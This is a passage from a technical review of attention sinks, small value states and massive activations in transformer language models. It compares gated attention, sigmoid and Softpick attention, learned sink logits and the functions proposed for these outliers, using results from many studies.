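This mixture makes a small value difficult to learn. The first layer computes its values before any massive activation exists, so v₁ depends on which word comes first. In later layers, the massive activation makes vₙ nearly the same for every first word, and a constant vector can't cancel one that varies. (If every text began with the same marker, v₁ would be constant too, and training could cancel it.)

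In ResFormer, the sink's value states were not as small, and both the sinks and the peaks in the residual stream were weaker. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the extra values disrupt the mutual reinforcement. The feedback account predicts this result. It also fits the earlier experiment with an extra key, in which fewer heads used that key as a sink when its fixed value had a larger norm.

However, ResFormer changes the values of all tokens, which may make heads useful more often. When Zhou and colleagues removed attention layers from the trained models, starting from the last, ResFormer's performance fell more than an ordinary transformer's. A head that is useful on more inputs needs a sink less often, whatever the size of the sink's value. The weaker sinks could therefore come from the more useful heads rather than from the larger sink values.

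Zhou and colleagues also trained SVFormer, a variant that allows a stricter test. All its layers use the first layer's values, so a word has the same value wherever it appears in a text. No head can give the first position a small value without making that word's value small everywhere, unless texts begin with a special marker. Strong sinks on ordinary first words in SVFormer would show that sinks can form without small values.

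### Which extremes survive the loss of another

The table combines these results with earlier experiments on small models for the Bigram-Backcopy task. A dash marks the extreme that the experiment removed or weakened.

| Experiment | Attention sink | Small value | Massive activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamping massive channels in Llama 3 8B | Collapses | Not measured | – |
| Clamping them in GPT-2 and Pythia-410m | Survives | Not measured | – |
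| Removing the first layer's output in a small trained model | Collapses | Disappears | – |
| Training with DynamicTanh | Survives | Not measured | – |
| Training with V-scale | Survives | Not reported | – |
| Training a one-layer model, which has no massive activation | Forms | Forms | – |
| Training only on late positions | – | Not measured | Survives, often much larger |
| Training with 512 small heads per layer | – | Not measured | Survives, but smaller |
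| Mixing in first-layer values | Weakens | – | Weakens |

The evidence is strongest for sinks without massive activations. It is weaker for massive activations without sinks, because the sink ratio either measures only sinks at the start of the text or, in models with small heads, doesn't reflect their larger number of sinks. The table has almost no evidence from language models on small values. Researchers have yet to show whether values stay small in large models without massive activations, or whether they return to normal size when sinks weaken.

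Measuring value norms in the models whose weights still exist would close part of this gap without new training. The DynamicTanh model would be especially informative because its sinks can't rely on the nearly constant vector that makes a small value easy to learn in Llama. If the values at its sinks are small anyway, small values do not depend on massive activations. If they are of ordinary size, the heads with sinks add a substantial vector to most tokens, so those sinks are not a no-op.

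The models trained only on late positions offer a similar check for sinks that weaken, once researchers have measured attention at those positions. If attention on the first token is also weak there, the feedback account predicts larger value states than in the standard model. If the value states are just as small and the huge activations are still present, that would suggest that the small values come from the first token's unusual vector and do not need high attention.

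## What happens when a head can output nothing by other means

The proposed feedback loop starts when a head has nothing useful to add but its attention weights must sum to one. If the head could output nothing directly, the loop should not start, and neither an attention sink nor a small value state should form. Researchers have tested this with gates that scale a head's output toward zero, with attention weights that need not sum to one, and with an extra softmax entry that absorbs unused attention.

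### A gate computed from the value

Bu and colleagues designed value-state gating specifically to break the loop. The model computes a gate between zero and one from each token's value vector and multiplies the value by it:

gⱼ = σ(w · vⱼ)

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ gⱼ vⱼ

Here w is a learned vector and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If gⱼ is close to 0, a later token can put all its attention on token j and still receive almost nothing from it.

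The gate also changes the gradient on the value. Let Uⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ uᵢ be the gradient that vⱼ would receive without a gate. With the gate, it is

∂L/∂vⱼ = gⱼ Uⱼ + gⱼ (1 − gⱼ)(vⱼ · Uⱼ) w

The second term comes from the value's influence on its own gate. Both terms contain gⱼ, so closing the gate removes nearly all of the value's gradient. If the gradient from 100 later tokens to a sink's value totals 95u, a gate of 0.01 reduces the first term to 0.95u.

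Bu and colleagues argue that earlier gates, computed from the layer's input xⱼ, leave high attention coupled to the pressure on values. Their own formula contradicts this. With gⱼ = σ(w · xⱼ), the gradient is

∂L/∂vⱼ = gⱼ Uⱼ

This also vanishes when the gate closes. The new design only adds the second term.

Unlike the other gate, a gate computed from the value cannot close when the value is tiny, because a value of zero gives σ(0) = 0.5. For the gate to reach 0.01, w · vⱼ has to be −4.6, so if w has length one, the value must have a length of at least 4.6. A value of length 5 pointing directly away from w gives a gate of 0.0067, and the token contributes a vector of length 0.033. A long value can therefore contribute as little as a drained one, so a test of this design should measure the gated value as well as the value itself.

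### Which token the gate belongs to

Bu and colleagues trained one model with each kind of gate and one without a gate on the Bigram-Backcopy task. The value-based gate prevented the sink and kept the start token's value norm close to that of other tokens. The input-based gate weakened the sink and narrowed the gap in value norm, but eliminated neither. All three models learned the task.

The formula for value-state gating does not explain this success. It gives each token a single gate, which has the same effect on every later token. The gate on "h" must be open for the head to copy "h" after "h", "e", so an ordinary character that attends to "h" also receives its value. To output nothing at that character, the head would still have to attend to a token with a closed gate, such as the start token. But Bu and colleagues found that attention was spread fairly evenly.

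Their appendix describes a different design, which fits the result better:

oᵢ = gᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here the gate is on the attending token, so the head can output nothing at an ordinary character, wherever its attention goes, and still copy at a trigger. The pressure on the start token's value now decreases when later tokens' gates close, not when the start token's own gate closes. The paper's gradient analysis therefore probably does not describe the model that produced the results.

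Bu and colleagues also trained BERT and OPT-125m, a small language model, and stored the finished models with 8-bit numbers. They compared the gates with a learned sink and with register tokens, which are extra tokens without meaning that heads can attend to. The table shows perplexity:

| Method | BERT | BERT, 8-bit | OPT-125m | OPT-125m, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 4.52 | 617 | 15.95 | 43.8 |
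| Register tokens | 4.53 | 914 | 15.85 | 123.8 |
| Learned sink | 4.53 | 4.79 | 15.92 | 17.3 |
| Gate from the input | 4.53 | 4.67 | 15.65 | 16.8 |
| Gate from the value | 4.52 | 4.64 | 15.49 | 16.4 |

Register tokens give heads another place to put unused attention, but the weights must still sum to one, and compression did as much damage with these tokens as without them. Each of the two gates prevented most of the damage, as did a learned sink. Which gate was used mattered much less. In BERT, the largest activation norm fell from 812 to 39 with the input-based gate and to 33 with the value-based one, and the gap between the two gates was well within the variation between runs.

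Bu and colleagues report outliers for these two models, but they don't report attention to the sink or value norms. Their evidence that gating preserves the value state comes only from the small task.

### Gating the values or the output

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared gate positions in a much larger model, with 15 billion parameters, 2.54 billion of them active per token. They trained each version on 400 billion tokens and computed the gates from the normalized input to the attention block. Gates on the values or on the heads' outputs clearly improved perplexity, while gates on the queries, on the keys or after the output projection changed it little.

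The table shows the average gate value, the share of attention on the first token, and the largest activation in each layer, averaged over layers:

| Gate | Average gate value | Largest activation | Attention on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,053 | 0.467 | 6.026 |
| On the output, one per channel | 0.116 | 94 | 0.048 | 5.761 |
| On the output, one per head | 0.172 | 98 | 0.073 | 5.792 |
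| On the output, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 286 | 0.301 | 5.801 |
| On the values | 0.221 | 125 | 0.297 | 5.820 |
| On the output, same for every input | 0.335 | 471 | 0.364 | 5.917 |
| On the output, limited to 0.5–1 | 0.653 | 892 | 0.451 | 5.900 |

Giving each head its own output gate, computed from the attending token, nearly removed the sink. In the gated model, the heads' outputs had an average magnitude of 0.71 before the gate and 0.05 after it. The average in the model without gates was also about 0.05, so the gated heads added about as much to the residual stream as heads that rely on sinks.

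A gate on the values applies to the token that receives attention, so it has the same limitation as the formula for value-state gating. It can empty a token for all later tokens, but not for only those where the head should output nothing. To output nothing, a head still has to attend to an empty token, which is consistent with the remaining 0.297.

Gating the values lowered attention to the first token from 0.467 to 0.297, a fall of more than a third, although Qiu and colleagues write that it does not reduce this attention. It possibly fell because the gates brought the values of many tokens close to zero, so unused attention no longer had to go to a single token.

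Massive activations fell by 88%, much more than the sink did. This may be because a gate can suppress the first token's contribution without the nearly constant vector that a massive activation provides in an ordinary model, though this explanation is untested. The result is further evidence that sinks can persist when massive activations mostly disappear.

The gate limited to values between 0.5 and 1 left the sink almost intact and still produced nearly half of the improvement in perplexity, so the improvement does not show that sinks are harmful. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the nonlinear step that a gate inserts between the value matrix and the output projection. Normalizing each head's output, which also adds a nonlinear step there, lowered perplexity to 5.847 without a gate.

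### What a gate has to depend on

A gate can replace a head's sink only if it closes for the right inputs. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this by computing the gates from different signals in their 7-billion-parameter models. The sink ratio is again the share of heads that give one early position more than 0.3 of their attention.

| Signal for the gate | Number of gates | Perplexity | Sink ratio (%) | Largest activation |
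|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 10.1 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
| Current hidden vector | One per channel | 10.0 | 4.5 | 202 |
| Current hidden vector | One per head | 10.1 | 6.4 | 186 |
| Current hidden vector | One for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2 | 316 |
| None (a learned constant) | One per head | 10.1 | 41.3 | 1,884 |
| Position | Not stated | 10.1 | 41.1 | 1,755 |
| The token's embedding | Not stated | 10.0 | 31.1 | 1,966 |

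A constant gate left most sinks in place. It can weaken a head for all inputs but cannot switch it off for only some of them. In the Bigram-Backcopy task, the current character alone determines whether the head is useful, so a gate based on the token's embedding would be enough. In ordinary text, such a gate lowered the sink ratio by only 15 points, compared with about 40 for a gate based on the hidden vector, which also contains information about the context.

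Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that a sink acts as an implicit gate that depends on the input. Their results also show again that massive activations can change in size while sinks barely change. The sink ratio was almost the same with a single gate for all heads as with a gate based on the token's embedding, but the largest activation was six times higher with the embedding-based gate.

A model also has to learn to close the gate during training. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, added output gates to models with about one million parameters and trained them for 1,500 steps. Average attention on the first token fell from 0.316 to 0.261. This is weak evidence that the gates had an effect, because three ungated runs that differed only in their random seed ranged from 0.089 to 0.455. The largest activation,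 averaged over layers, fell more clearly, from 75 to 36.

The average gate value in these models was 0.686, so the gates stayed mostly open. That is close to the 0.653 in Qiu and colleagues' model with gates limited to 0.5–1, which also kept its sink. The small models' results are therefore consistent with those of the larger ones, because the small models never learned to use the gate for a no-op.

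### Attention weights that need not sum to one

Another approach changes the attention weights. In sigmoid attention, the weight on each token is σ(sᵢⱼ), regardless of the other tokens' scores. If there are 100 tokens and each score is −7, the weights add up to 0.09, and the head outputs almost nothing.

Gu and colleagues trained small language models with this function on 5 billion tokens. To measure sinks, they divided the weights by their sum so that they could be compared with softmax weights. The share of heads that gave the first token more than 0.3 of the attention fell from 18.18% with softmax to 0.44%, and the loss fell slightly, from 3.73 to 3.70.

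Gu and colleagues also trained a version that divides the sigmoid weights by their sum inside the model, and sinks returned in 30.24% of heads. This is an unusually clean control because the two versions differ only in that division. In models with one billion parameters, unnormalized sigmoid attention reduced the share of heads with sinks from 45.11% to 2.46%, with a slightly higher loss (3.10 instead of 3.07). They found no massive activations in the sigmoid models at either size.

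Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, kept a denominator but allowed weights of exactly zero:

aᵢⱼ = max(exp(sᵢⱼ) − 1, 0) / Σₗ |exp(sᵢₗ) − 1|

A token with a negative score gets no weight but still enlarges the denominator, so the remaining weights can sum to less than one. If all scores are negative, the head outputs zero.

Zuhri and colleagues trained models with 340 million parameters on 52 billion tokens and models with 1.8 billion parameters on 104 billion. At the same threshold of 0.3, 63% of heads in the smaller model and 15% in the larger one had a sink with softmax, while none did with Softpick. Softpick also reduced the largest activation in the smaller model from 240 to 45.

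The figure of zero may overstate the effect. Zuhri and colleagues do not mention rescaling the weights before applying the threshold, and Softpick weights can be small even in a head that attends to a single token. Suppose the first token has a score of 3 and 99 others each have a score of −2. Softmax gives the first token a weight of 0.60. Softpick gives it 0.18, which is below the threshold, even though every other token has a weight of zero. The published attention maps do show heads that ignore the first token or switch off completely, so the disappearance of the sinks is not only an artifact of the threshold.

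Softpick matched softmax in the smaller model but not in the larger one, where it scored 43.5% on the language test LAMBADA, compared with 49.4% for softmax. Two possible causes are that small weights made it harder for heads to pass on information and that some heads never became useful. At the end of training, 21% of the larger model's heads produced essentially zero output for at least 95% of tokens, compared with 9% in the smaller model.

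### An extra entry in the softmax

A learned sink logit is a smaller change to softmax. Each head has one more score, b, which counts in the denominator but has no value vector:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ))

The weights on real tokens then sum to less than one. If b is fixed at zero, exp(b) is one, so the function is softmax with one added to the denominator.

This extra entry is a gate in another form. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that the new weights equal the ordinary softmax weights multiplied by

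σ(log Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ) − b)

If Z is the sum of the exponentials of the ordinary scores, adding exp(b) to the softmax denominator multiplies every ordinary weight by Z / (Z + exp(b)), which is the sigmoid of log Z − b. This factor acts as a gate and approaches zero when all scores are low compared with b.

The formula shows why adding a fixed 1 helps less in long texts. With 1,000 tokens at a score of zero, the gate is 0.999, so the added 1 does almost nothing. To lower the gate to 0.05, every score would have to fall to about −9.9. A learned b of 9.9 also lowers the gate to 0.05, with the scores still at zero.

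An attention sink whose value is exactly zero works the same way, with the sink's score in place of b. The head's output is then ordinary attention over the other tokens, multiplied by a gate. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* also treats ordinary attention and attention with a learned sink as implicit gating. The main difference is that b is the same for every token, while a sink token's score depends on the query, so the gate can respond to the attending token separately from the other scores. But b is a single stored number and needs no massive activation to give a token a distinctive key.

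Zuhri and colleagues compared several of these changes in short training runs of the 340-million-parameter model. The table shows the percentage of heads that gave the first token more than 0.3 of the attention, and the largest activation in absolute size:

| Attention function | Heads with a sink (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 34.89 | 271 |
| Softmax with one added to the denominator | 16.36 | 84 |
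| Learned sink logit | 8.78 | 107 |
| Softmax with an output gate | 2.00 | 49 |
| Softpick | 0.00 | 59 |
| Softpick without negative scores in the denominator | 25.60 | 312 |

The last row is a partial exception to the prediction. That function also lets a head output zero when no score is positive, yet many sinks formed and the activations were larger than with softmax. This is probably because the head cannot approach zero gradually. As soon as one score is positive, even 0.01, that token receives all the weight. Once every score is negative, the gradient on the scores is zero, so the head cannot learn to attend again. The function must be able to express a no-op, and gradient descent must be able to reach and leave it in small steps.

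### Gates and learned sinks in released models

Developers have adopted both ideas in large models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models (2025) use learned sink logits, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) uses an output gate. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) compares the two on the same texts. In GPT-OSS, real tokens do not act as sinks and there are no massive activations. Qwen3-Next still has attention sinks, but they are weaker than in the other models tested.

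One kind of outlier remained in GPT-OSS. Certain channels stay large across tokens and inputs, a pattern the paper calls a "residual sink". These channels differ from massive activations, which appear at only a few tokens, so the need for a head to output nothing does not directly explain them.

Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also uses gates. According to Rizwan and colleagues, 24 of its 93 layers combine softmax attention with an output gate. The other 69 use a form of linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of distributing weights over tokens. The researchers also note that Kimi K3's technical report includes benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks or massive activations.

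These models show that the changes work at full scale, but they are weaker evidence about causes than the controlled experiments because they also differ from older models in data, size and other parts of their design.

### A need for a no-op does not imply feedback

Attention sinks weaken when a head has a gate that can close or attention weights that need not sum to one, as the feedback account predicts. But either change, like ReLU attention in the Bigram-Backcopy task, lets the head output nothing without a sink, so the extremes in attention and value states would also weaken if attention alone drove the value state.

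Rizwan and colleagues reduced the need in another way, by changing what the model had to predict. Their models read a sequence of symbols and answered a question about it at the end. The first token received 0.316 of the attention when the loss covered every position, but only 0.049 when it covered just the answer, close to the 0.044 that even attention would give. With the answer-only loss, heads no longer had to avoid harming predictions at the other positions. However, the model also had far fewer predictions to learn from, which could also explain the drop, since Gu and colleagues found that sinks appear only after effective training. Accuracy on the answers was about the same in both versions, but at 32% to 33% it was not far above the 25% that a model could get by repeating any of the possible answers in the text.

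Contrary to the feedback account, Ran-Milo attributes sinks to softmax normalization rather than to training dynamics. This claim is stronger than the theorem supports, because training could still produce sinks through feedback.

With an output gate, sinks nearly disappear even though the head still uses softmax and tokens still compete for attention. Competition between tokens is therefore not enough to produce strong sinks when a head has another way to output nothing.

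Gates on the values could test feedback more directly, because they leave some need for a sink but add a new way to make a token's contribution small. Researchers could measure the first token's value before and after the gate in each head of a model with these gates. If small contributions make heads attend to a token, the remaining sinks should have small gated values, even where the values before the gate are of ordinary size. Researchers could then train more models with the first token's gate held open to test whether those small contributions help cause the sinks.

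## What outlier features do for the model

When a head has another way to output nothing, it mostly stops relying on an attention sink. Sinks therefore seem to work as an off switch, but researchers have proposed several other functions for them and for the massive activations that accompany them. (Some researchers also use the older term "outlier features" for massive activations.)

Much of the disagreement concerns two effects that a sink has on a head's output. If w is the attention weight on the sink, v is the sink's value, and r is the output that the head would have without the sink, then

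output = w v + (1 − w) r

The sink adds the vector wv to the head's output and multiplies the rest, r, by 1 − w. A head with 0.95 of its attention on the sink keeps only a twentieth of r.

### A constant added to the output

Sun, Chen and colleagues emphasize the added vector. They argue that massive activations act as biases, which are fixed vectors that a layer adds to its output whatever the input. To test this, they changed the massive activations once, in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run as usual. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five tasks:

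| Massive activations | Llama 2 7B perplexity | Llama 2 7B accuracy (%) | Llama 2 13B perplexity | Llama 2 13B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95 | 4.88 | 71.94 |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75 | 5,729 | 37.50 |
| Set to their average over 100 texts | 5.47 | 68.94 | 4.88 | 71.92 |

Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did not harm the models. The models therefore depend on the massive activations, but the exact values carry almost no information about the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that particular tokens hold these activations because every later token can attend to the first token, and because periods and line breaks have little meaning of their own to lose.

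However, although a constant activation gives the sink a nearly constant key and value, wv can still vary because w also depends on the query. An and colleagues found that attention on outlier tokens in Llama 2 7B ranged from 20% to 95% across heads and tokens, so wv could vary almost fivefold. Replacing the activations with their average would also do no harm if the sink's value were exactly zero and the sink worked only by scaling r. The test therefore shows that the model relies on a constant vector, but not what it uses the vector for.

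Small value states don't rule out a bias either. In the earlier example, where w is 0.95 and the sink value has length 0.1, wv has length 0.095 and the rest of the output has length at most 0.05. The bias would be small compared with an active head's output, but it could make up most of a dormant head's output.

Sun, Chen and colleagues also trained GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in every head. The model did not develop massive activations. They took this as evidence that the explicit bias from the added keys and values had replaced the implicit bias from massive activations.

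### A scale that depends on the text

An and colleagues trained five versions of GPT-2 to separate the two effects of such an extra key and value. In the table, o is the ordinary attention output for one token, and k′ and v′ are the extra learned key and value. The number b is the share of attention that k′ receives in the softmax alongside the real tokens, and S(x) is a scale that the model computes from its input.

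| Version | Output | Massive activations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | o | Form |
| Fixed bias | o + v′ | Form |
| Context-dependent bias | o + b v′ | Form |
| Extra key and value | (1 − b) o + b v′ | Do not form |
| Explicit scale | S(x) o | Do not form |

The extra key takes a share b of the attention and leaves 1 − b for the real tokens. The output has the same form as with an ordinary sink, so the extra key and value can provide both of the sink's effects, addition and scaling. The context-dependent bias can provide only the addition, and the explicit scale only the scaling. Since massive activations disappeared only when the model could scale o, the earlier GPT-2 result probably came from the factor 1 − b rather than the learned bias.

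A bias can't replace scaling because o changes with the text. A context-dependent bias bv′ would bring the output to zero only if o equaled −bv′, so o would always have to lie along one fixed line. Scaling o by a number near zero brings the output close to zero whichever direction o points.

The experiment used one training run per version and compared activations but not attention or value norms. It also did not include a version with an extra key whose value is fixed at zero, which would scale o without adding anything. Gu and colleagues trained such a model, and the extra key completely replaced the first token as a sink. An explicit scale also removed the outliers from a Llama-style model with 120 million parameters, so the result is not limited to GPT-2.

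The scale made GPT-2 much easier to compress, although it increased the number of parameters by less than 0.1%. An and colleagues stored the weights as 8-bit numbers in one test and set the smallest half of the weights to zero in another:

| Model | Perplexity | With 8-bit weights | With half the weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 27.24 | 93.44 | 7,235.68 |
| GPT-2 with explicit scale | 26.95 | 29.22 | 39.47 |

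The 8-bit test compressed weights but not activations, so the improvement probably came from fewer extreme weights. If one weight is 1,000 times the average size and sets the scale for the others, each 8-bit step is about eight times the average size, and most weights round to zero.

Pruning the smallest weights leaves the extreme weights in place, so extreme weights can't explain the collapse that follows. More likely, the model collapses because some of the removed weights multiply large activations. A weight of 0.01 on a channel with a normalized value of 55 contributes 0.55, as much as a weight of 0.55 on an ordinary channel.

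The scaled model learned faster at first, but the two models ended with similar losses. The outliers therefore made GPT-2 harder to compress without making it noticeably better or worse at prediction.

### Keeping tokens distinct

Scaling down a head's output also limits how much tokens influence one another. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is why sinks are useful in deep models. Attention averages information across tokens, and repeated averaging makes their vectors more alike. If every layer moved each token halfway toward the common average, differences between tokens would shrink by a factor of about 4 billion over 32 layers. Residual connections and feed-forward blocks counteract this, but Barbero and colleagues believe large models still need protection from too much mixing.

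They derive an upper bound on how strongly a small change in token i at the input can affect token j after L layers:

sensitivity ≤ Cᴸ × Σ (ᾱ₁ ᾱ₂ … ᾱ_L)

The sum runs over all paths from i to j, with one step per layer. Each ᾱ is the attention along one step, summed over the heads, plus a small term if the path stays at the same token. C limits how much a layer can amplify a change. If a sink takes 95% of the attention in every head, a step between two ordinary tokens carries at most 1/20 of the weight it could otherwise have, and a path with three such steps carries at most 1/8,000.

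The first token is especially suitable as a sink because the causal mask keeps changes in later tokens from reaching it, so it cannot spread them. A sink in the middle of a text could pass on changes in any token before it.

To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt for Google's Gemma 7B, for instance "greatest" to "best". When they removed the start-of-text marker, the change spread much further through the model and attention became more even. But removing the marker may have damaged the model in other ways, as it did in some of the small models they trained. The table covers models with 120 million parameters in which tokens could attend only to their own document and to a marker fixed at the start. The sink ratio is the share of heads that give the first position more than 0.3 of their attention.

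| Start marker in training | Start marker in the test | Sink ratio (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 28.23 | 2.67 |
| Before each document | Yes | 83.33 | 2.67 |
| Before each document | No | 50.24 | 2.68 |
| Always in first position | Yes | 90.56 | 2.67 |
| Always in first position | No | 0.00 | 7.78 |

A model that always sees the marker in training comes to depend on it. If Gemma also depends on it, the wider spread of changes could be part of a general failure. The other rows raise a separate problem for the theory, because the loss was 2.67 both for a model with sinks at the first position in 28% of heads and for one with sinks there in 91%. Unless other tokens served as sinks in the first model, most of the sinks in the second were unnecessary for good predictions.

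The theory predicts more sinks in larger models, because depth and extra heads create more paths. Barbero and colleagues confirmed this in the Llama 3.1 family, where they counted heads that give the start marker more than 0.8 of their attention. The last column follows from their figures:

| Model | Layers | Heads | Heads with a strong sink (%) | Heads per layer without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
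| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 45.97 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.49 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.29 | 28 |

The 70B model has twice as many heads per layer as the 8B model, but the same number lack a strong sink. Larger models may have more heads than they can use on a typical text. That would raise the share of heads with a strong sink even if mixing were not a problem.

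Barbero and colleagues also describe a head in Gemma 7B that becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker. In their example, the marker's value was the smallest and the apostrophe's the largest. The head works much like the one in the Bigram-Backcopy task. The example also shows that the mixing theory depends closely on the no-op, since a sink reduces mixing by making a head's output small.

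### Marking tokens for later layers

Some sinks may instead pass on information. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose a mechanism they call "catch, tag, release". In their account, a group of tokens attends to the same sink (catch), and the sink's value adds the same vector to each of them (tag). The tokens carry this vector in the residual stream to later layers, which can use it to tell the group from other tokens (release).

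They illustrate it with a two-layer model that has to average the numbers after a separator. Each number x starts as the vector (x, −1), and the separator as (0, −s), where s is large. With s = 10, the mechanism works as follows:

1. In the first layer, the score between two tokens is the dot product of their vectors. A number after the separator has a score of 10 with the separator and, if the numbers are close to zero, about 1 with each number. With 20 numbers to choose from, it gives the separator 99.7% of its attention.
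2. The separator's value is (0, 10), while the value of a number is (0, 1). Adding the attention output turns each number after the separator into about (x, 9). Numbers before the separator become (x, 0), and the separator becomes (0, 0).
3. In the second layer, the score is the product of the two second coordinates. The last number therefore has a score of about 81 with every tagged number and 0 with everything else, so it averages only the tagged ones.

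Zhang and colleagues write that simple tasks such as averaging "necessitate" this mechanism. Their theorem shows only that the mechanism works, because the proof starts from chosen weights and does not rule out other solutions. The abstract of the revised version, *Attention Sinks* (2025), makes the weaker claim that the mechanism can solve a minimal problem and emerges when a model is trained on that problem.

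The evidence from language models comes mainly from Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model. In one head of layer 3, later tokens attended to two different sinks, and the head's outputs were grouped by sink. Similar groups were still visible in the input to the feed-forward block of layer 17. But both the sinks and the groups could follow the structure of the text, so the groups' persistence does not prove that later layers use the tags.

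Zhang and colleagues looked for such a use by compressing the model 50% with each of three methods. One of them, OATS, preserves simple large-scale patterns in the weight matrices, which the sinks seem to depend on. The compressed models scored about the same on exam questions when given no worked examples. As the number of examples grew to five, the OATS model began to outscore the others, and the model compressed with SparseGPT did not improve at all. This fits the idea that tags help separate the examples, but the methods also differ in how much they preserve of everything else in the model. A more direct test would remove only the tag vector from the residual stream and check whether the benefit of the examples disappears.

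The revised version reports that tags can carry meaningful information, such as whether a statement is true. It also reports that the mechanism occurs in reasoning models and involves more heads there.

### Fixed parameters and short-range attention

Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that massive activations act as fixed parameters for the whole model, while attention sinks bias individual heads toward nearby tokens.

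The idea of fixed parameters comes from normalization, which gives a token with massive activations a nearly constant key and value in each head. This pair resembles the learned k′ and v′ in the GPT-2 experiment. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* and *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* disagree about what the head does with the pair, but both explanations need it to be stable. Storing such a pair explicitly for every head in every layer of Llama 2 7B would take only 262,144 numbers, or about 0.004% of the model's parameters.

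*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* gives further evidence that the vector is constant. In Qwen3-4B, which adds no start marker, the first token's vector was almost the same for inputs from different tasks and stayed stable through the middle layers. The paper argues that this rigidity makes attention less responsive to the input. A constant key alone doesn't imply that, because the queries can still vary. Ruscio et al. (2025), in *What Are You Sinking?*, interpret sinks as reference points for a stable coordinate system. A constant vector would suit that purpose too, so finding one doesn't show which explanation is right.

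A sink scales the attention on all other tokens by the same factor, so it can't by itself shift attention from distant tokens to nearby ones. For example, if 4,000 distant tokens each have a score of 0 and one relevant nearby token has a score of 13, the nearby token gets about 110 times as much attention as all the distant ones together, with or without a sink.

The sink matters when no nearby token is relevant. Without it, the head would spread all its attention over the 4,000 distant tokens. A sink with a score of 10 cuts their combined share to 15%. The sink can therefore help a head specialize in nearby tokens, but only by letting the head output little when none of them is relevant. This is the same scaling that An and colleagues describe.

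Sun, Canziani and colleagues support the short-range theory with models that differ in which positions count toward the training loss. They measure the sink ratio with a threshold of 0.3 on texts of 64 tokens.

| Positions in the loss | Perplexity | Sink ratio (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1 | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3 | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
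| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0 | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 30,634 |

The last three models learned from about the same number of positions per text, so a lack of predictions to learn from can't explain the fall in the sink ratio. The paper concludes that sinks form mainly to help with predictions from short contexts. But the ratio would miss any sinks that appear only at later positions.

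The first three rows also seem to contradict Barbero and colleagues, who found almost no sinks in models trained on texts of 128 tokens and many in models trained on texts of 2,048. In these rows, making the texts 16 times longer raised the sink ratio only from 42.1% to 46.0%. The stage of training may explain part of the difference. Barbero and colleagues trained much smaller models on 5 billion tokens and saw sinks develop faster with longer texts until their number leveled off. Longer texts may therefore affect how early sinks form more than how many the model ends up with. Measuring both sets of models at several points in training, with the same test texts, would show whether this is right.

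### Can a sink with a small value carry information?

Tagging conflicts with the other explanations if all sinks have small values. In the averaging example, the separator's value is ten times as long as an ordinary one, the opposite of a value-state drain. A drained sink could still mark tokens, because tokens that attend elsewhere receive something and those that attend to the sink do not. But this wouldn't show which of two drained sinks a token had attended to.

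Even large values wouldn't help if they were the same for every sink, as they nearly are within each head of Llama 2 7B. The two sinks in Phi-3 Medium must have had different values to produce separate groups. Tags for whether a statement is true would also need a value that changes with the text, which a fixed parameter can't provide.

Zhang and colleagues avoid most of this conflict by limiting their proposal to sinks that appear later in the text and depend on its content. They accept that the first token may act as a bias or switch heads off. The mixing theory is also mainly about the first token, which can't pass on information from later tokens.

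The possible extent of tagging depends on how many sinks have small values. An and colleagues found small values at outlier tokens in most heads and layers of Llama 2 7B, but they give no percentage. In Guo and colleagues' measurements of OLMo on Wikipedia passages, only the first token had an unusually small value. In DeepSeek-14B, however, sinks that formed in the middle of the network also had small values. None of these studies reports how many sinks have small values.

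The answer also depends on what counts as a sink. Su and colleagues define sinks as tokens that receive very high attention despite contributing little information. Under that definition, a token that passes on a useful tag might not count as a sink, and the share of sinks with small values would be high almost by definition. A more informative count would select sinks by attention alone, separate the first token from later ones, and compare each sink's value norm with the median for the same head. It should also check whether the value changes with the text, because a long but constant value could be a bias rather than a tag.

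### What a model needs and what it only uses

Trained models can depend on massive activations, but training can also produce models that do without them. Setting these activations to zero ruins Llama 2, yet Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with far smaller activations that predicted text just as well. The optimizer may help cause massive activations, since they appeared in Guo and colleagues' small models trained with Adam but not in those trained with plain gradient descent.

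Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that models can also do without sinks and perform no worse. Their best evidence comes from gated models, but there the gate can turn a head off in place of the sink, so heads may still need some way to turn off. In models without gates, making the heads smaller also reduced sinks but made predictions worse.

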